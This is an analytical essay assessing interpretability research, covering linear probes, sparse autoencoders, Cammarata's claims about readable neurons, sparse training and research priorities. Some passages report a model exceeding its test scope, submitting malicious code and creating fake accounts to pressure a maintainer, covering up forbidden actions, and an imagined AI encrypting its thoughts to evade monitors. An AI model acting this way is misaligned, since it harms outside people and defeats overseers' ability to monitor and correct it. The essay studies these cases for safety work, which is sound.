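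Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This trust partly reflects habit. Written reasoning had just misled the company, and Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Researchers don't yet have a record of when white-box evidence is right, but it may deserve more weight once they do.

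In a separate incident, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Anthropic and AISI analysed the incident independently and published their findings on the same day. Independent analysis guards against a developer judging its own model too leniently, which no tool for reading activations can do.

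Lindsey cites both investigations as evidence that safety work now needs interpretability, because both required working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability is suited to that question, but in the four incidents Anthropic learned more from rerunning transcripts than from examining activations.

### Which successes needed a mechanism

Several of the best results require access to a model's activations but no understanding of how the model computes anything. Linear probes have the clearest practical record. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines them with separate classifier models to catch jailbreaks, using about a fortieth of the baseline's computation. Part of that saving comes not from the probes but from sending only suspicious conversations to the classifiers that need more computation. The probes themselves add little computation because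 they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

The table separates these cases into detection, where the researcher has already defined what to look for, and discovery, where the researcher is finding out what there is to look for.

| Task | Kind of work | Was an account of the mechanism needed? | Closest cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging harmful prompts | Detection | No, a linear probe was enough | A separate model that reads the prompt |
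| Testing Sonnet 4.5 with less awareness of tests | Intervention | No, one direction was enough | More realistic tests, which are hard to write |
| Explaining the answers in Russian | Discovery | No, a description of the activations was enough | A search for mismatched languages |
| Explaining the misreported sum | Discovery | Yes, to show which answer the model relied on | More sums with rigged results |
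| Explaining the Mythos 5 attack | Discovery | No, and internals added little | Rerunning edited transcripts |

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) went further into the mechanism in *Circuits Updates*. They examined multiple-choice questions on which pressure from harmful content had lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy to 48.1%. Steering a single feature connected with refusal brought it back to 93%. The model evidently still had the knowledge, and something related to refusal was interfering. Researchers would also have to try rewording the questions to show that the fix required knowing the circuit.

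SAEs do better at discovery than detection because researchers can't train a probe until they can name a target and collect examples of it. After that, a probe can use everything in the activations that helps to identify the target, while an SAE is limited to the features it happened to learn. Discovery is also much harder to score. Researchers can compare detectors on a test set, but no test set shows which ideas a team would have had without its tools. Interpretability may therefore look worst on the tasks that are easiest to measure, although the difficulty of scoring discovery also makes it easy to excuse a tool that finds nothing.

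### Were the returns "roughly nonexistent"?

In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott claimed that more than a decade of interpretability research had produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. Their evidence includes SAEs, the Chinchilla study, and older methods that excited people and then disappointed them. One of the older methods is saliency maps, the pixel-highlighting techniques that Segerie also distrusted. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In BERT, an early language model, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset.

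The pattern is a good reason to distrust an appealing example that nobody has tested. But saliency maps are weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability, because they don't try to identify the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour. The list also leaves out the auditing game, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. Teams in the game used SAEs to help find a real, deliberately hidden fault, though this didn't prove that SAEs were necessary. "Roughly nonexistent" was too strong for the whole field even then, but it was close to true of practical tasks on which SAEs or circuits had beaten a well-tuned simple method.

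The record since then is harder to judge because Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for directions across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. The Sonnet 4.5 audit did almost exactly this. The audit counts against their claim if mechanistic interpretability is defined broadly, but under their narrower definition it supports their advice to work with representations rather than neurons and circuits. NLAs fall between the two, since they describe what a set of activations represents without explaining how the network produced it.

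The attribution graph for the misreported sum is a better counterexample, because it traced the answer through the network and answered a question that the transcript had left open, but it covered only one sum. To refute the narrower version of the claim, researchers would need to show that circuit analysis correctly explained a series of real faults after a black-box team with the same budget had tried and failed to explain them.

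## Could the returns rise instead of falling?

The largest costs so far come from particular tools, especially sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and from the hours skilled people spend reading the output. Either could change. Explanations might constrain one another, so that each neuron a researcher understands makes the next one easier. A better method might remove an obstacle that slows every project. AI systems might do the work so cheaply that less valuable explanations become affordable. If the average explanation becomes half as valuable but costs a tenth as much, the return on each dollar rises fivefold.

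*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata on 15 October 2026, is the most discussed case for rising returns. Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence as showing that neurons are too tangled to study directly. If he is right, the field has spent years building tools to solve a problem that mostly doesn't exist.

### The cat-and-car neuron

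One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as responding to unrelated things. When he came back to the same grid of images, he spent a few seconds wondering what they might have in common and saw a V shape. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

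The V-shape label was invented after the fact, which alone would make it weak evidence, but it also fits other images. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. That claim is more modest than "it's a V-shape neuron", because someone who knew only the new label might not guess how often the V belongs to a cat.

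The same 2020 paper introduced the idea of superposition with a circuit. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron learns to detect new things during training, each extending an earlier one. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a reasonable extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture of unrelated things.

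The two explanations imply different amounts of work for researchers. Under superposition, many other groupings of features would have served the network almost as well, so a researcher learns very little from which features share a neuron, and a tool such as an SAE has to separate them first. Under recursive generalisation, the grouping is a clue to how the network works, so a researcher can start with the neurons.

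Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1, which originally had almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added ordinary improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car and a larger one had a neuron for each kind. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed them the most. This is better evidence than the story about the V because he varied the number of neurons, and a shortage of neurons is supposed to cause superposition. It still depends on his own judgement of what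 counts as interpretable.

Image models may also have features that readable neurons don't capture. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that had not shown up in individual neurons.

### Where superposition may survive

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, a theory that would explain it. Evidence against superposition in neurons therefore doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

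Features are most likely to overlap in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlap there but not among the neurons of the feed-forward steps (also called MLPs). She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference.

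A study by three MIT researchers fits this division. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they examined the output layers of four families of open models, with up to about 70 billion weights. These models must represent tens of thousands of tokens with lists of only a few thousand numbers. The researchers found that every token had a representation, and that the representations overlapped by an amount that shrank in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the length of the list. This is good evidence that language models pack their lists tightly. Cammarata's argument about neurons could still be right, but researchers would still need tools for separating overlapping features. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, forecasts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need different tools for the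 residual stream, the neurons and attention.

### How many neurons have one job?

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent models a neuron takes two readings from its input and multiplies them:

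*activation = SiLU(g) × u*

Here *g* is the "gate" reading and *u* is the "up" reading. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When *g* is large and positive, the gate is open, and the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on *u*. The two signs can have different effects on the rest of the model.

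Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If 100 neurons have 200 poles and 180 of those poles have one main job, the other 20 could belong to 20 different neurons. Only 80 neurons would then have one main job at each pole, and even in those, the positive and negative jobs might differ.

Press coverage often compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. thezvi, who thinks the essay is a real contribution, warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and used a different test. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron had fired, wrote an explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 as a perfect match. About 1.7% of the neurons had explanations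 that scored above 0.7, and this was on the most lenient of the project's measures. A neuron could score low because it responded to a mix of unrelated things, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because GPT-4 was bad at predicting activations from a good description.

The closest comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata took a random sample of 500 of its neurons and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap. But the measure has changed from whether an explanation predicts a neuron's activations to whether the neuron has one main meaning. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. It could easily pass the newer test but do badly on the older one if the explanation were only "*Titanic*".

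| Result | Model | What the researchers counted | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An AI-written explanation predicts the activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

Cammarata says these numbers are imprecise. The share depends on how far into the weak activations a researcher looks and on what counts as one thing. He included a score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. He puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% in small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations.

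The estimate also depends on how often the judge finds a common theme in messy poles. Suppose the judge approves every clean pole and half of the messy ones. If it approves 90% of all poles, then 80% are clean. If it instead approves 80% of the messy ones, the same 90% means that only half are clean. People and language models are both good at finding themes, so the rate of false approvals matters more than the sample size.

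### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata answers that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that the observer hasn't yet found a good explanation for it. In a frontier language model he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found that both contained "pr" words. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point with an imaginary neuron whose activation rises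 when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but someone who didn't know the concept would think the neuron was responding to unrelated things.

This is a good reply to anyone who gives up on a neuron too early, but it doesn't answer Nanda's complaint about definitions. A theory is hard to prove wrong if its defenders can always ask for more time to find the unifying concept. Researchers can solve this by testing the concept on new inputs, as with the snail's shell, and reporting how often such tests fail.

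Nanda also worries that explanations of individual neurons may be incomplete. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and knowing what each one usually does wouldn't reveal the plan. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center goes further, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the Goodfire researcher's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

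Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because most of a network's complexity is in the interactions between its neurons. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, which makes 442,368 neurons but more than 5 billion pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. A team could label every neuron correctly and still know little about what the pairs do, let alone larger groups.

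Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts, who generally defends the field, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. According to a post that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's Leo Gao, who favours ambitious research, was among the specialists who thought the essay was "fine", and much of the euphoria came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability. Cammarata's employer sells interpretability tools and gains from the claim, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its boldest suggestion is that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, which he calls "highly speculative".

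### The technical paper and the first outside tests

On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion promised in the essay. Cammarata is a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% figure.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. By the earlier rule for converting loss into training compute, that is like losing a quarter of the training compute with an exponent of 0.1, or a little under half with an exponent of 0.05. When OpenAI replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4 with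 its SAE's approximation of them, the effect was like losing 90%. The comparison favors the neurons, because Tigges and colleagues left the strongest ones to compute exactly as before. Their test shows that a reader could ignore most neurons on a given token, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the neurons that remain.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes" to find out what the neuron does. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the others. This is a sounder test than looking for a theme in the passages that activate a neuron, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron's output. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

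AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and other models tried to use it. Given only the description, a judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching it off. Agents could also use the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be difficult with a bad description.

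The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire on only about 16% of the flagged passages.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, have since tested neurons by looking at what each one adds to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the evangelist. The two have no obvious connection except their name, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts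 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This supports Cammarata's view from outside his company, although it measures something slightly different. A neuron could add one concept each time and still add different concepts at different times.

Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks, and the results resemble the SAE comparisons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Because using neurons didn't require training a dictionary or collecting labels, they could be an easy way to begin an investigation, even if a probe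 does better once there are enough examples.

A test across model sizes was less favourable. The pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
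|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person reading one label a second would need more than 79 hours to read the labels for all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. Most questions about a model would involve far fewer neurons, but the trend counts against the idea that bigger models are simpler to read. inneratom-ai also argues that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out an always-active group of neurons. With that group included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Nobody has yet published a check of this work, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim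 directly.

### Does understanding compound?

Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each part a person solves narrows the options for the parts around it. If researchers know what an unfamiliar neuron's inputs represent and how later neurons use its output, few explanations of that neuron will fit. He also thinks larger models help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He therefore suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. "Deception", for instance, may turn out to consist of several smaller mechanisms that researchers would recognise only once they understood the surrounding parts of the network.

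Returns will rise this way only if what a team learns saves more work than the growing difficulty adds. In an invented example, a team explains a model's neurons in ten equal batches, starting with the easiest, and each batch is inherently 20% harder than the one before. If what the team learns from each batch cuts the work on every later batch by 25%, each batch takes 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes 39% as long as the first. If it cuts the work by only 10%, each batch takes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes twice as long as the first. Cammarata's essay makes a plausible case that the savings exist, but doesn't establish that they outweigh the growing difficulty. A team with automated tools could easily log the hours each batch takes, which would help settle the question.

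Mistakes can compound as well. If an explanation relies on the explanations of five neighbouring neurons, and each is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time (assuming the errors are independent). If each is right 99% of the time, that rises to 95%. Wrong explanations are harder to notice than wrong jigsaw pieces. Nothing fits next to a wrong piece, but a language model asked to explain a neuron can nearly always produce something that seems to fit.

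Compounding would be worth more if it carried over from one model to the next. Shone and Dunlap found some sign of this in fine-tuned models, which developers had trained further for a particular purpose. The models' new behaviour reused functions that their neurons already had, so a company that had mapped its base model might need to examine only what had changed in each fine-tuned version. There is less reason to expect findings to carry over to a new model trained from scratch.

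### Training models to have simple circuits

If ordinary networks are too tangled, developers could train less tangled ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. In an ordinary language model almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. The researchers kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand survived. With so few connections, the model cannot easily spread a computation across many parts.

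They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, and they treated the part that remained as the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The model could still do the task with only this circuit, and failed when the researchers removed the circuit's few connections.

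Another circuit decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A long text should therefore dilute the signal. The researchers found that it did, and used this to make the model answer incorrectly. Critics such as Segerie had found this kind of prediction, from mechanism to behaviour, missing from most of the field, though this one concerns a very small model.

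In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described one of the best-known circuits in an ordinary model, GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Their circuit for this used 26 of the model's 144 attention components, in seven groups, and some of the components took over when the researchers switched others off. The 26 components contain about 5 million weights, or about 197,000 each. The account doesn't explain what most of these weights do, whereas the description of the quotation-mark circuit goes down to individual connections.

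This contrast exaggerates what sparse training achieves, because the tasks and models both differ. OpenAI's own comparison is fairer. On the same tasks, its sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $10,000 to train would cost $1 million to $10 million, which a large company could afford as an experiment. Matching one that cost $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They have early results on training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, as a readable stand-in for it. However, an explanation of the stand-in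 is useful only where the two models work in the same way.

If Cammarata's argument holds, the neurons of ordinary models would already be readable, which weakens the case for devoting this many resources to sparse training. Some case remains, because a neuron with one clear function can still take inputs from thousands of others, and sparse training reduces the number of connections to trace.

### When machines produce the explanations

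In 2023, OpenAI used a language model to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a task no team of people would have attempted. Most of the explanations were poor. Since then, researchers have moved from a fixed routine to agents, which are AI systems that choose their own experiments and revise their ideas based on the results.

In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents that played its auditing game with the planted objective. A single agent found the cause of the model's behaviour in 13% of attempts. When another AI system combined the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one right answer 75% of the time. Real attempts probably fail in similar ways, but some of the gap between 42% and 75% may come from the difficulty of recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

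This kind of labour is getting cheap. Balsam discusses a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month ($12,000 a year). The earlier estimate of the field's size was based on a cost of $500,000 a year per researcher.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous website, presents the results of many cheap experiments. Its creators strengthened each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, once in each direction, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 strengthened, it said it was a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and according to the site, no human has checked the labels.

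Each odd reply is a possible lead. The smallpox neuron might represent viruses, diseases, or something less obvious, or the push might have just disrupted the model. The creators reran 580 of the clearest cases under three different computing arrangements, and 536 gave the same kind of reply each time. Spending five minutes on each of the 34,220 would take one person about 2,850 hours, almost two working years, and five minutes isn't long enough to find out what a neuron does.

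Checking therefore becomes the main cost once hypotheses are cheap. If producing a hypothesis costs *g*, checking it costs *k*, and a fraction *p* of hypotheses are true, then each confirmed explanation costs

*(g + k) / p*

Suppose that *g* is $1, *k* is $50 of a researcher's time and *p* is 20%. A confirmed explanation then costs $255. Making the hypotheses free would reduce this only to $250, whereas raising *p* to 40% would halve it to $127.50, so better agents would help more than cheaper ones.

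An automated check at $2 would reduce the cost to $15. But if it wrongly approved 10% of the false hypotheses, it would accept 20 true ones and 8 false ones out of every 100, so 29% of the accepted explanations would be wrong. Explanations with that error rate may be good enough for choosing what to investigate next, but they would be a poor basis for an audit or for a map in which each explanation depends on its neighbours.

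Goodfire's agents can check a good deal without human help, because they can test whether a description predicts a neuron's activations. These tests are much better at showing what a neuron usually does than at finding its rare uses. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. If only one in 1,000 of its strong activations involved a tornado, a random sample of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time, and "Colorado" would seem to be a complete description. An agent can easily draw a larger sample, but it would need about 30 million activations to have a 95% chance of finding a mode that appears once in 10 million, and that is for one neuron out of hundreds of thousands.

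## Should further effort go to full understanding, to near-term uses or elsewhere?

Two of the largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have stopped treating a full explanation of neural networks as their main goal. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks it is still the right goal. They have all seen roughly the same experiments, but they disagree about how far away a full explanation is, how to tell whether the research is on course, and what the same researchers could achieve in the meantime.

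### DeepMind starts from a problem it can test

In December 2025 DeepMind's team argued that researchers should pick a safety goal first and then a proxy task that tracks progress towards it. Nanda, Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether success at the task would convince them that the goal was closer. Suitable tasks include finding a hidden goal that someone has deliberately given a model, and predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour.

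The team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompts, written reasoning, steering and probes before inventing anything more complicated. Nanda, Smith and colleagues still leave room for curiosity, but they advise starting in a setting that is likely to be useful anyway, setting a time limit, and then validating any findings on a proxy task. For example, a researcher who notices an odd pattern in a model's activations might study it for two weeks, then move on unless she can show that it helps predict when the model will lie.

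These rules come partly from the team's regrets about its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. The team now thinks it made serious tactical errors. It kept improving the trade-off between an SAE's reconstruction error and the number of dictionary items in use, but nobody knew what a lower error meant if it wasn't zero. The team feels it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned much more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks, though the results were mostly disappointing.

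DeepMind's team thinks one more interpretability researcher would do more good working on a specific safety problem than pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. The team says it can't rule out that the latter would work with enough time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to stop trying. Its view holds only if partial understanding is useful and full understanding is so distant that one more person would barely bring it closer. Neither condition requires advanced AI to arrive soon, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful.

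A weaker premise is that success on today's models is evidence of success on later ones. A proxy task has to use an existing model, and a method that finds a planted goal in this year's model could fail on one with a different design. Choosing tasks carefully, as the team suggests, helps but can't remove the problem.

The argument also depends on comparative advantage. If interpretability researchers are no better than others at solving a particular safety problem, others might as well solve it. DeepMind's team thinks its tools, skills and habits of mind give it an advantage in some neglected areas. It acknowledges that the resulting work is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but doesn't think the label matters much.

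The team still sees considerable value in basic science. For instance, it wants researchers to find out whether a model trained on invented documents really believes the false facts in them, and whether models can report on their own internal states. The answers could clarify what alignment work should aim for, though they would not directly fix any model.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team used to have a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable components and describe how the components interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

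One reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to explain the causes in a way the public can follow. Another is that it wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens, in both training and use, and worries that models' written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. It also wants to predict how a training method will affect the resulting model's alignment.

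The last of these needs basic science, and the team still does some, on model cognition and on generalisation (how behaviour learned in training extends to new situations). But it now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction, so it can investigate something like a belief or an intention without first identifying the neurons involved.

Other funders shouldn't simply copy this decision, because Anthropic has strong reasons to pay for such work itself. The decision is stronger evidence about how fast the ambitious programme is progressing, because Anthropic had invested heavily in it and could have kept it at full size if the team had expected it to deliver within a couple of years.

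### What happens when models write less down

White-box work can become more valuable as models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, even if the tools stay the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 conversations. A monitor that reads its written reasoning catches 900 of them, and a white-box monitor catches half of the remaining 100, or 50. If a later model writes down less of its thinking and the first monitor catches only 600, the white-box monitor would catch half of the remaining 400, or 200. This assumes that the later model's activations are no harder to read. They might be, so a developer has to test this.

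In principle, a model could stop leaving any useful traces. A commenter on Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* imagines an AI that encrypts its thoughts, so that it passes every behavioural test and leaves nothing an overseer can read.

Developers could also try to keep written reasoning informative. DeepMind's team regards it as surprisingly useful but fragile, because a change in training could accidentally pressure a model to make its reasoning look good. The team suggests that interpretability researchers build better measures of whether this is happening. The journalist Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has begun to assess how a major algorithmic advance would affect monitorability before adopting it. Keeping written reasoning informative may take fewer resources than building a white-box replacement. But a developer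 that rejects a more efficient design gives up the efficiency gain, and its competitors may adopt the design anyway.

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI may soon provide better evidence. thezvi quotes a list of claims that Apollo will examine, including the claim that reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. If Apollo finds that such reasoning could go undetected, funders will have a strong reason to fund more white-box monitoring. If Apollo's findings support the claim, that work will be less urgent, at least for the models Apollo examined.

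### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao, giving his personal opinion and not OpenAI's, compares two ways to fix a computer program. A programmer can make the program print a few values as it runs and then guess what went wrong, but each run gives only a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer look inside the running program, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, for example when a model might be scheming (behaving well in order to pursue a hidden goal).

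Gao also thinks such knowledge will last longer. He compares many pragmatic safety methods to repairing software by changing settings until it works again. People who do this don't know why the repair worked, so they can't tell when it will stop working. Advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice that a new design will break it.

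Gao rejects the complaint that "full understanding" is too vague to aim at, because developers have made rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence, which is also hard to define. Researchers can measure how small a circuit is, and how well a model performs when they remove everything else. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But researchers can't use those tests to tell which of two methods is better, so useful feedback has to come from weaker tests, which Gao accepts have flaws. He adds that researchers have little incentive to adopt a stricter test, since their results will look no more impressive than older ones, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

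Gao proposes starting with small models. Making an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, might teach researchers enough to make an interpretable GPT-2, so a method too expensive for large models could still be a necessary step. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the benefit would be large enough to justify trying. He doesn't quantify the benefit or the odds of success, so his argument supports having an ambitious programme but doesn't establish how big it should be.

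Gao's tests measure whether researchers are explaining more of a model, while DeepMind's proxy tasks measure whether an explanation is useful. An ambitious programme could do well on Gao's tests for years before it produced any benefit.

In the most searching reply to the essay, a commenter asks what someone who "fully understood" a model would be able to do. If she had to answer any question about it from her own knowledge, the goal would be out of reach, because a model contains far more detail than a human mind can hold. Even if she could look up the relevant details for each question, she could be certain of an answer only if she knew that nothing elsewhere in the network made it wrong, which again requires all of the detail. A weaker goal is for her answers to be much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but models often compensate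 when a researcher switches a part off, which makes even a good approximate answer hard to get. The commenter also doesn't see why anyone would call this weaker goal ambitious.

This is a serious problem for the promise of *full* understanding, but a much smaller one for the research. Programmers find debuggers useful even though a debugger never proves that a whole program has no bugs. The same commenter wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they are especially likely to give safety researchers new abilities and to remain useful when AI designs change.

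### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, who had made a similar argument against Segerie, objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change. He thinks asking each project for a path to impact, especially within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and certainly not before they had the theories. Ngo was more worried about other parts of AI safety than about DeepMind's team. He sees a generation of researchers who look for easy, marginal improvements and no longer try to solve the whole problem.

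One person replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements, and that several of them together could greatly reduce the risk. Another pointed out that curiosity had driven much of AI's development, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers did want to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field set this aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that a theory like this is easy to fit to past events.

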